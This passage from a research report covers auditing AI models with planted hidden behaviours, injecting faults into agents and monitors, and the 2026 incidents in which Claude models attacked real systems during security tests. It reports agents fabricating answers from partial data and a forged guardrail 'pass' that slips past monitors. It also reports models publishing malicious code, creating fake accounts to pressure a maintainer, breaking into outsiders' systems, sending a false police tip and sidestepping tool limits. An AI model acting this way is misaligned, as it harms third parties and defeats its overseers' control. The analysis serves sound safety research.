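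Planting can also introduce a second fault by accident. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched their first set of transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted, they found that some models carried on past the end of their answer and made up the user's reply. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger confession training. The cause was that some training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments.

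### The model organism lottery

AuditBench's results can't fully separate the effect of the planting method from the strength of the behaviour. If a model trained on demonstrations flatters people less often than one trained another way, an auditor will find the flattery harder to catch, regardless of the model's internal workings. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the behaviour's strength constant and change only the planting method.

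Researchers trained 61 models from two small open ones, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The planted behaviours were harmless: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

The researchers used seven training methods. Six add the behaviour after the model's normal training, using demonstrations, documents or pairs of better and worse answers, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh adds it during normal training, at the stage where OLMo learns from about 378,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers changed or added pairs amounting to less than 2.5% of the total. This method is closer to how a developer might give a model an unwanted tendency without noticing.

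The team measured how often each model showed its behaviour on relevant prompts, then adjusted the amount of training data and the size of the training steps to bring the rates closer together. On 435 new prompts, the rates for nearly all versions of a behaviour were within six percentage points of the rate for the version from the seventh method. The team also tried 1,000 unrelated prompts to check that the models didn't bring up submarines in their answers. They left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results because the behaviour was too easy to guess from ordinary answers.

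The researchers then applied four interpretability techniques, which look for the behaviour in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). In the main tests, all four compared the planted model's activations with those of the model it came from:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words.
- Activation steering adds the average difference back into the planted model, which exaggerates whatever the training changed. An AI investigator then reads the resulting text and guesses the behaviour.
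- The logit lens translates activations into the words they would make the model most likely to produce.
- The Jacobian lens is a variant that works better on a model's early layers.

The prompts for the oracle and for steering were unrelated to the planted behaviours, so these techniques had to find a fault while it was dormant.

The table gives the logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models. The last two columns show how much of the probability fell on words relevant to the planted behaviour.

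| Training method | Mentions submarines in military contexts | Relevant words, last layer | Relevant words, layer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer pairs within normal training | 80.5% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Answer pairs afterwards, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Answer pairs afterwards | 74.9% | 20.8% | 10.1% |
| Demonstrations afterwards, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
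| Demonstrations afterwards | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

These models behave almost identically, but in the last layer the planted behaviour is 20 times as visible in one as in another. A researcher who had trained a model only on demonstrations would probably conclude that the logit lens works very well, but one layer earlier that model is the hardest of the five to read. Even the 68.7% comes from a judge that knew which words to look for, which a real auditor would not know.

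The other techniques also gave very different results for different training methods, and the ranking of the methods depended on the behaviour and the original model. The most consistent finding was that behaviours planted during normal training were hard to detect. With the oracle and with steering, they had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score every time. Adding unrelated data, which is supposed to make planted models more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it made the behaviour clearly harder to detect in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. The differences between methods seem unlikely to be due to chance, since shuffling the training data changed the results very little, though the team tested this only on the cake models.

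Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, training a clean OLMo on answers from a planted Gemma, or a clean Gemma on answers from a planted OLMo, until it showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher. The oracle identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original planted models but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The rate was 5.6% for distilled models whose teacher had learned from pairs of answers. This may be because the distilled models were never trained on the artificial text, only on ordinary-sounding answers in which the behaviour sometimes appeared.

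These percentages may not apply to audits of large models, because the study used tiny models with harmless behaviours and didn't test an investigator that could hold long conversations. An auditor of a leading company's model may also have no suitable earlier version to compare it with, which would make the techniques less effective. But the objection to planted models doesn't depend on the exact figures. If models that behave the same way can differ this much in how easily an auditor finds the behaviour, a test that uses one planting method can't show how good the auditor is in general.

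### Checking the planted model first

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) suggest that damage from the planting causes part of the variation. They describe two cake models that both show the planted behaviour about 71% of the time by their measure. One answers ordinary questions normally, while the other gets stuck repeating itself. Most earlier studies didn't measure the general quality of a model's conversation, so they would have treated the two as equivalent.

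Wang and colleagues propose checking every planted model against the original in three respects:

| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is installed | It appears when the trigger is present and not when the trigger is absent |
| General ability is preserved | Scores on a test of general knowledge, and the quality of ordinary conversation |
| Output is natural | Whether a judge can tell the model's reasoning from the original's, and whether its activations on unrelated text give away the planted topic |

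The measure of natural reasoning works like a blind tasting. A judge sees a piece of reasoning and says which of the two models wrote it:

naturalness = 2 × (1 − share of correct answers)

A judge who guesses is right half the time, which gives a score of one. Eighty models from another collection, Pando, averaged 0.467, so the judge must have been right about 77% of the time. The score improved significantly when Wang and colleagues retrained the models on pairs of better and worse answers.

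*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) shows why it is necessary to check that a planted behaviour is installed. Its researchers compared 13 AuditBench models with an ordinary Qwen 3 14B, the smaller model on which the AuditBench team had also trained its behaviours. They decided in advance that a model would pass if it showed its behaviour on more than half the relevant prompts and was clearly more likely to do so than the ordinary model. Only seven of the 13 passed. The AuditBench team had originally checked only whether each model showed its behaviour more than an untrained one. If an auditor finds six of 13 planted behaviours, its coverage appears to be 46%. But if six of the seven it missed are in models that hardly show them, it has found six out of seven. Those six resemble the faults in the Delta-4 network that never became errors,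 which the engineers left out of their coverage figures.

Models that hide knowledge need a further check that they still have it, because otherwise there is nothing to discover. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) tested models trained to do badly on purpose at finding difficult software weaknesses, but not easy ones. None of the models fully met the requirement of still knowing about the weaknesses they failed to report, partly because even the original model couldn't find the difficult ones reliably.

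*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that models with narrow extra training contradict themselves when researchers ask the same question repeatedly, whereas leading companies' models are much more consistent. A model that gives a harmful answer 60% of the time might have a steady aim that it sometimes hides, or it might have no settled position at all. These cases would probably call for different audits, but most tests of models with planted behaviours measure only how often the harmful answer appears.

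Wang and colleagues found a cheap way to repair some of the damage. They averaged the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights

In a medical model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before. As q fell further, the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning returned almost to normal, but at 0.6 the bias became too weak for the model to be useful.

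Wang and colleagues audited 163 medical models with planted biases and found that damaged models weren't always easier to audit, so testers can't simply adjust their results downwards to correct for damage. Models biased by the patient's race revealed more about the bias if they had kept more of their medical ability, while models biased by gender revealed less if they had kept more of their conversational ability. Among 19 of the lottery models, the logit lens worked better on those that had stayed closest to the original, so realistic models aren't necessarily harder to read.

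Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations and warn that developers could train models to pass the checks without making the models more realistic. The checks seem most useful for rejecting bad test cases, since passing them doesn't show that a model resembles one that went wrong by itself.

### What a detection rate measures

AuditBench's 35.5% is a coverage figure for one investigator, with one budget, looking for 14 behaviours that one team planted in four ways. It isn't the probability that the same investigator would discover a real misaligned aim, or a safe lower or upper limit on that probability. Leaked training text probably makes the planted models too easy to audit, while training them not to confess may make some harder to audit than a real case.

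Planted bugs and false weapons were more reliable for comparing safeguards than for predicting how many real faults a safeguard would catch. When behaviours are planted in AI models, even the comparison can depend on the planting method. On AuditBench's document-trained models with milder confession training, techniques for examining a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger confession training, the same techniques scored almost four percentage points lower than conversation alone. A company that tested only the easier models might therefore buy tools that work poorly on the harder ones.

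Running the investigator more often would not solve this, because it would reduce the margin of error but not the differences between groups of models. With 896 runs, the usual margin of error on 35.5% is about three percentage points. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, a difference of 29 points. For questions about planting, AuditBench is therefore closer to a sample of four groups than a sample of 56 models.

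Testers therefore need several methods of planting behaviours, preferably including distillation and training that resembles a developer's own. They should report results for each method separately, because an overall average depends on how many models they made with each. A tool that works on models made with every method is less likely to be detecting the traces of just one.

They should also withhold at least one planting method from the people who build the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models, all with the milder confession training. This may partly explain why the tools did so much worse on models with the stronger kind.

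## AI agents with failing tools and corrupted weights

AuditBench puts unwanted behaviours into models on purpose. Agents also go wrong by accident, such as when a database returns half a table or a memory error changes one of the model's weights. These accidents resemble the hardware faults in Delta-4, because nobody times them to evade the safeguards. But a language model may notice the fault, work around it, or carry on as if nothing had happened.

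### Partial data and refusals

Kaynar and colleagues, who ran the half-table test, gave four agents 30 tasks that needed two to seven tool calls each. The agents worked with real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line, which the researchers made fail in nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary, and a second attempt worked half the time. The other six faults were permanent, but every task had another route to the right answer.

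An AI judge sorted the final answers from the 2,100 faulted runs into three groups. The answer was correct in 45.6% of runs. In 37.1%, the agent failed honestly, for example by reporting that the data was unavailable. In the other 17.3%, it fabricated an answer, meaning that it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Fabrication in this sense includes innocent mistakes like the $32,000 total.

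The type of fault made a large difference. These are the results for six of the nine:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data returned | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

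Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times failed honestly in 82.2% of runs and fabricated an answer in only 7.0%. Agents rarely question partial data, because it doesn't look like a failure. Partial or malformed data faults fired in 609 runs, and in 554 of these the agent repeated the call at most once.

An agent can produce a plausible total from half the rows, but a refusal gives it nothing to work with. To test this explanation, Kaynar and colleagues took 27 of the tasks and changed only what the faulty call returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a refusal. This is better evidence than the table because the task, tool and timing were the same in all three cases. Plausible data can't be the whole explanation, though, since agents still fabricated an answer after about one refusal in six. Llama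 3.1 8B, the weakest agent, did so almost as often after a refusal (33%) as with partial data (37%).

The 38.3% in the table may understate how often agents fabricate answers when they receive partial data. It covers all 324 runs scheduled to have that fault, including those where the fault never fired or changed nothing. If all 124 fabricated answers came from the 223 runs in which data went missing, the rate in those runs was 56%. The true rate is probably between the two figures, because agents sometimes fabricate answers for other reasons.

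Agents gave few correct answers after a permission error, partly because the test stopped them from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers lifted this restriction, the rate of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9% for one agent, DeepSeek-V4. Kaynar and colleagues count this as successful recovery. But in a test of oversight, an agent that gave itself access to a forbidden file would have bypassed a safeguard, even if its answer was right.

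### Checking answers with code

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents. After the first visible error in a run, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent up to five corrections. It then checks the final answer.

In an early version, the monitor simply judged whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were right. The other 33 were presumably honest reports of failure, so well under half of the rejections were useful. The monitor was judging whether answers were true without any means of finding out. The researchers therefore replaced most of this judgement with code:

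1. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, a program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that differs.
2. The program rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool's output. The recalculation comes first so that this step doesn't reject a correct total that appears in no single row.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate its result and then checks that.
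4. For the remaining answers, an AI model decides only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once, so a mistaken rejection does less harm than a permanent block would. The full monitor reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth step, 13.4% of answers were fabricated and 54.7% were correct. For one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, fabricated answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

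The monitor was weakest against partial data, the most harmful fault. It reduced fabricated answers by 38% overall but by only 16% when the tool returned partial data, from 38.3% to 32.1% of runs. For example, if the program recalculates the $32,000 total from the rows the agent received, it gets the same sum and accepts the answer. The step-by-step review doesn't help either, because it begins only after a visible error. The monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

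The monitor failed because it relied on the same incomplete data as the agent. A more capable model might flag problems more often, but it would still need outside information, such as the number of rows in the full table. Instructions to the agent don't provide this information. A prompt telling agents never to fabricate values reduced fabrication overall, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%.

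### Errors that agents don't see

Other researchers have found the same weakness with different tasks and models. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether six models treated a tool's response as a problem. They did so in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of runs where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% figure overstates detection, because the models also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs where the tool had worked properly. Without fault-free runs, a tester would have counted such false alarms as detections.

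Asking the agent to check each result made no difference in the one pair of models Kraishan tried it on. The detection rate for wrong values was 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool for testing such repairs. It records a normal run, then repeats it with one tool response changed. The developer applies a repair and runs the agent again with the same fault. On the weakest of the five agents tested, automatic retries raised the score on timeouts from three out of ten to ten out of ten. When the tool returned out-of-date information, none of the repairs tested raised that agent's score above four out of ten. A retry works when the tool recovers, but repeating a request for an old census figure returns the same figure.

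*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) collects faults from 57,240 discussions of problems and changes in open-source tools for AI agents. Explicit errors made up 71.2% of these faults, and silent faults, in which a tool returns wrong content without an error, made up 19.1%. The rest were late or missing responses. If agents miss explicit errors and wrong values at the rates Kraishan measured, silent faults would make up more than half of the faults that agents miss, though they are about a fifth of all faults.

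This calculation is rough because it combines different tools and tasks. The true share of silent faults may well be higher, since people can't report a wrong value they haven't noticed. Iannillo and colleagues warn that their records contain too many permanent faults, which are easier to reproduce and report, and they describe the collection as a stress test.

With faults drawn from this mix, the average task-completion score fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of ten. However, in 55 of the 450 faulted runs, no fault reached the agent, often because it had answered from memory without calling a tool. Without these runs, the fall was 67%.

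### Whether the agent could have known

An agent that believes a false report may have ignored evidence against it, or may never have seen any. In the flight-booking fault used by He and colleagues, for example, a tool reports a change that never happened. An agent that then tells the customer the flight has changed has ignored evidence only if it had already seen that the booking was unchanged.

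He and colleagues define this evidence strictly. The agent must read the booking after the attempted change, because an earlier reading would show the old flight whether or not the change later worked. It must also read the same booking, from a record the injector hasn't altered. A tester then needs three timestamps from each run: when the false report arrived, when the evidence arrived, and when the agent first used the information.

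In 101 of 141 runs, or 72%, the agent relied on the false report. Combining the published figures for the five models shows how much the timing mattered:

| When evidence of the unchanged booking appeared | Runs | Agent relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent first used the information | 57 | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents with timely evidence ignored it in 17 of 57 runs, or 30%. The 72% figure is a fair measure of how often a false report spreads, not of how often agents ignored the evidence.

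The other 84 agents could have checked the booking before replying to the customer but didn't. A company could address this weakness by making the software reread every booking after a change, whereas an agent that disregards what it reads needs a better model or an independent check. The models differed greatly in how often they checked. GPT-5.6-luna saw the unchanged booking before using the information in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once, while DeepSeek-v4-pro never saw it in 30 runs.

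Small details of the interface also affected how often agents checked. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the booking, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which agents relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. Since the agents were the same, such scores partly measure the interface.

Agents do not always use the evidence they see. In another test, the researchers changed the return date of a round trip to a date before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same tool response, yet agents accepted the impossible return date in all 149 runs.

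The final message can also give a false impression of which agents did best. In the flight-change runs, 26 of the 27 agents that received evidence late had dropped the false claim by the end. But 14 of the 17 agents that had the evidence in time and relied on the false report anyway still maintained the claim. A late correction may be useful, but it doesn't undo whatever the customer did after hearing that the flight had changed.

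The same distinction applies to monitors. If a monitor misses a harmful action, testers should check whether the material it could read before the action contained the evidence. If it didn't, the company should give the monitor more information, because a better model would have the same problem. Automated scoring isn't yet good enough to settle such questions alone. The best automatic method that He and colleagues tried on all their faults found the exact step where an agent first relied on a falsehood in only 45 of 88 cases. Human reviewers who located that step nearly always agreed on it.

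### Faults between components

The flight-booking fault occurs between the agent and its tool, so the tester doesn't have to alter either of them. *When Agentic Executions Fail* applies this approach to other connections as well. Its researchers placed interceptors (small programs that can delay, change or redirect whatever passes through) at four kinds of boundary:

| Boundary | Examples of injected faults |
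|---|---|
| Agent and tool | An error message, a 15-second delay, altered output |
| Agent and language model | An oversized response that crowds the model's working context |
| Agent and guardrail check | A "pass" verdict for a request that the guardrail should block |
| One agent and another | A late reply, or a task sent to the wrong agent |

The researchers injected ten kinds of fault into five applications, including one that writes database queries and one that evaluates job candidates. They ran each combination of fault and application on five inputs, which gave 250 faulted runs, and added 25 runs without faults. A program compared each faulted run with a fault-free run on the same input to confirm that the fault had left the expected trace. When the trace was missing, the researchers repaired the injector instead of dropping the run. Dropping difficult cases would have made the remaining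 faults look easier to detect than they were.

They then removed all signs of the injection from the records and asked AI models to identify the fault. The best model's first guess was right in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 9% for random guessing. Its top three guesses included the right fault in 24 of 25 cases where a tool had failed, but in only one of 25 where a guardrail had been bypassed.

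A forged "pass" looks exactly like a real one, so the models usually concluded that nothing was wrong. Giving them a fault-free record for comparison didn't help, because the guardrail had passed the request in that record too. A monitor that reads the guardrail's verdicts will therefore miss this fault unless it also judges the request itself.

A company that relies on guardrails should therefore inject this fault, just as the Delta-4 team damaged the controller that contained the self-checks. Testers must use requests that the guardrail would normally block. A forged "pass" on a harmless request changes nothing, so the run would not test the remaining safeguards.

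In the opposite of the flight-booking fault, an action succeeds but its confirmation never arrives. The agent may then repeat the action, or the log may omit it. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted actions such as updating a support ticket and used a separate record at the target system to check what had happened. With three simpler designs, the action occurred more than once in 117 of 200 cases where a crash or repeated request could cause duplication. A fuller design, which gave each action a fixed identity so that the target could recognise repeats, produced no duplicates.

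When Xu switched off the step that compares the agent's log with the target after a crash, there were still no duplicates. But in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, the system couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. An investigator relying on that log would have the same difficulty. The fuller design was also slower, handling only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one.

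Researchers can also inject faults within a single agent. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) lists 15 types of fault, some of which disturb an agent's own reasoning while others disrupt coordination between agents. Reasoning faults are probably harder to match with real failures than a slow tool or a lost message.

### Two flipped bits

A fault can also be in the model's weights. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested three open models with 27 or 30 billion parameters. For each faulted run, they picked one weight at random, flipped two of its bits, and left the change in place for the whole run. In this report's terms, this is a compromised model, even though no attacker was involved. Of the 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 had a fault.

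The researchers flipped two bits because the error-correcting memory in modern graphics processors can repair a single flipped bit. This memory usually detects a double error but can't repair it, so the program would often stop instead of continuing with a damaged model. However, *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes that some processors, and some parts of the chip, lack full error correction.

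Real faults of this kind are rare. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents of silent data corruption in 35 million processor-hours of training. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 processors would have one about every eight days. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) counts ten double-bit memory errors in one group of newer processors. Neither figure measures how often a running agent has a silently damaged weight, so the injected runs can only show what might happen when an agent has one.

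Many runs broke down in obvious ways. On a set of multi-step tasks, damaged models repeated one token until they reached the length limit in 1.3% to 11.3% of faulted runs, depending on the model. None of these runs recovered, partly because the test ended a run when the model produced no valid action. Damaged models also made malformed tool calls, but in up to a quarter of those cases they still completed the task, for instance by comparing the call with the tool's specification and trying again.

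The fault didn't necessarily cause all these malformed calls. Qwen3.8-27B had by far the highest rate, 61.4%, yet it completed more tasks with faults (57.0%) than without (51.0%). Rubey and colleagues give the rate of malformed calls only for faulted runs, and the undamaged model may produce many of them too.

In a few runs, the model wrote fluently and made valid calls but misread a number, changed a transaction without good reason or sent an escalation to the wrong place. A monitor that looks for gibberish or invalid commands would miss all of these errors. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar problem in tests without agents. Models could look resistant to flipped bits when judged by average accuracy, but a closer look at their text showed a marked decline in quality.

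### How much could be chance

Rubey and colleagues also used scenarios in which an agent can choose a harmful action. The share of runs with such an action rose in one model and fell in the other two:

| Model | Without a fault | With a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Granite 4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

The results are weak evidence that random damage made the first model more dangerous, because they come without margins of error and the numbers of runs appear to be small. All the fault-free rates are multiples of 1/18, so each may rest on only 18 outcomes. The faulted rates fit about 90 runs per model.

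If so, the first model's rate rose from 6 out of 18 to 38 out of 90. The difference is about nine percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 24 points. Tripling the number of fault-free runs would reduce the margin only to about 16 points. For each of the other two models, 5.6% would mean one harmful run out of 18. If that run had been harmless, the fault-free rate would be zero, and the faults would seem to have made the model worse instead of better.

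Chance could therefore explain all three changes, although the data don't rule out a real effect. Rubey and colleagues say such studies need more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

That variation can be large. Kraishan ran the same model on the same task twice without any fault, and the two runs left the files and accounts in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. Runs matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time with a timeout and 60.4% with a silently altered value. A tester who expected fault-free runs always to match would blame these faults for the differences in about 40% of runs, though most of those differences would have occurred anyway. Of the four faults Kraishan injected, only removing a tool clearly changed the final state, lowering the match rate to 39.9%.

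One way to reduce this problem is to test the same damaged model many times. Rubey and colleagues ran the full set of tasks on a model with one fault, which had already led it to obey instructions that an attacker had hidden in its data. The attacks succeeded 43.0% of the time, up from 31.0% without the fault, while the share of ordinary tasks completed hardly changed, from 56.0% to 58.0%. In tasks that used the messaging service Slack, the attacks' success rate rose from 57.0% to 92.0%.

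This is better evidence that a random fault can weaken a model's resistance to attack without visibly harming its work. A company that checked only whether its agents completed their tasks would probably not notice. But the researchers chose this fault because it had already caused trouble, so the results can't show how common such faults are. To estimate that, they would have to run a random sample of faults many times each, with enough fault-free runs to measure the ordinary variation.

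## AI incidents of 2026 as a source of fault models

Testers who inject software bugs can copy them from records of real bugs. Detailed records of faults in AI agents began to appear in the summer of 2026, when several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, disclosed that models had attacked real people or companies during security tests.

The incidents that Anthropic and AISI have analysed in most detail began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do.

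### A fault in the model and a fault around it

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, describes four incidents in exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner.

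AISI deliberately left internet access on in its tests. Cyber Daily reported that set-up mistakes had left the exercises with no apparent solution. AISI also hadn't thought it necessary to forbid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

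| Model and test | Fault in the surroundings | Fault in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Internet connection open by mistake | Explained away signs that the internet was real, and published a malicious software package |
| Internal research model, Anthropic's test | The same, and the practice target shut down after 24 hours | Concluded that the internet was a replica, and broke into an outsider's system |
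| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's test | The same, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it had permission to attack |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's test | The same, and the command for giving up did not work | Treated outsiders' machines as part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5, AISI's test | Open internet, and no apparent solution | Attacked a real person's project while calling the person simulated |

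Each incident required both a fault in the model and a fault in its surroundings. On a closed network, the same reasoning would have harmed nobody, and a more careful model would have stopped when it reached the real internet. The model's fault was dormant until the fault in the surroundings activated it. If a company repairs only the network, the model's fault remains, and another mistake could activate it.

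Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it had reconsidered how much weight to give those statements. It showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning in which it clearly made that judgment. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It lists recklessness as a second fault, because the models kept trying to finish the task even when that could do harm.

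Testers can easily overlook the lack of a way to quit a task. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task. When Anthropic reran the internal research model from the point where its target disappeared and told it how to end the task without penalty, the model quit within four turns every time. Testers should therefore include tasks that can't be completed, both with and without a way to give up.

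Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases, including some from everyday work inside the company. Claude reached data that required a fee or an access token, got around the limits of a web tool, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Here too it helps to separate the fault in the environment, a limit that an agent can easily sidestep, from the fault in the model, which is sidestepping it without asking.

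### How late people found out

AISI's technical report, quoted on Willison's weblog, states that the institute's agents were active from 25 to 28 July. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The other incidents took much longer to discover.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Approximate latency |
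|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI's security team, from network traffic | Three days at most |
| False tip to the police | July | Anthropic | Two months |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April onwards | Anthropic, in a search that began on 23 July | Three months for the earliest |
| Early Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR in August | Seven months |

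Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both 2026) report that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In the Delta-4 experiments, this would have counted as a fault that the system tolerated without detecting. Anthropic didn't know about the problem for two months, so it could not have withdrawn the tip or prevented a repeat in that time.

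Outsiders sometimes acted faster. The public repository where Mythos 5 had uploaded its malicious package removed the package within an hour. AISI's detection also came from network traffic, which doesn't depend on how an agent describes its actions.

These delays affect which incidents become public. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident. A company that never searches has nothing to disclose, so ranking companies by the number of incidents they report would be a mistake.

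The incidents a company finds also depend on how it searches. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 runs, but overlooked a set of transcripts that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is fairly good evidence that there were few other break-ins over the internet. It is much weaker evidence about other failures, such as an agent quietly damaging code inside the company, because the first scan looked only for signs of internet access.

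Testers can use the known incidents to decide which kinds of fault to include, but not to estimate how common each kind is, because the incidents over-represent cyberattacks, tests without the usual safeguards, and harm that leaves a trace on somebody else's computer.

### Replaying an incident with different facts

A recorded incident is only one run, and the model might have acted differently in another. Researchers can restore the record up to a chosen point, change some of the information the model was given, and let it continue many times to measure whether the harmful behaviour still occurs. Changing the information in this way is a form of fault injection. A simulator without internet access answers the model's commands, so they don't affect real systems.

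In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps, and the researchers edited this summary. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the project's maintainer had no connection with the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

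Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays in which the summary contained the full set of clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25. When they stopped the task and asked, though, about four clarifications were enough for the model to usually answer that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. A tester who only asked questions would have wrongly concluded that four clarifications would prevent the attack.

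Because the clarifications accumulated, these results show that more information didn't help, but not which facts might matter to other models. Anthropic's replays changed single facts. For Opus 4.7, it measured how often the model still acted against the real company's website:

| Added to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the company had existed for years | 67% |
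| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining actions after the notice only read data. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so more proof did not change its behaviour, but information about permission did.

Mythos 5 acknowledged that a system might be real in about 11% of replays without technical signs of this and 88% with them, but it left its permitted area in about 45% of replays in both cases. When told outright that the machine was on the public internet, it dropped its original plan every time, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The two models did similar damage for different reasons, and a set of test faults should cover both reasons.

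A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Company rules often appear once, at the start of a task that may run for thousands of turns. A tester could measure how well the rules keep their effect by placing the same incentive to break them early in some runs and late in others.

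Replays can also correct a record that makes a model look better than it is. In the original incident, the internal research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. It did the same within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point, so the good outcome seems to have been partly luck.

The replay percentages estimate how the model acts once it is in the situation being replayed, not how often a new run would go wrong, so they are closer to coverage than to a failure rate. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of about 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500, presumably because few runs combined an open connection with a task that seemed impossible. The replays start when those conditions already exist, and often after the model has already misbehaved.

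### Running monitors over the same records

Anthropic also ran two existing safeguards on the recorded incidents. One was an offline monitor, which checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The other was the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which can block an action before it happens.

| Incident | Offline monitor | Actions that auto mode would have refused |
|---|---|---|
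| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, but only because the model mentioned the harm | 7% |

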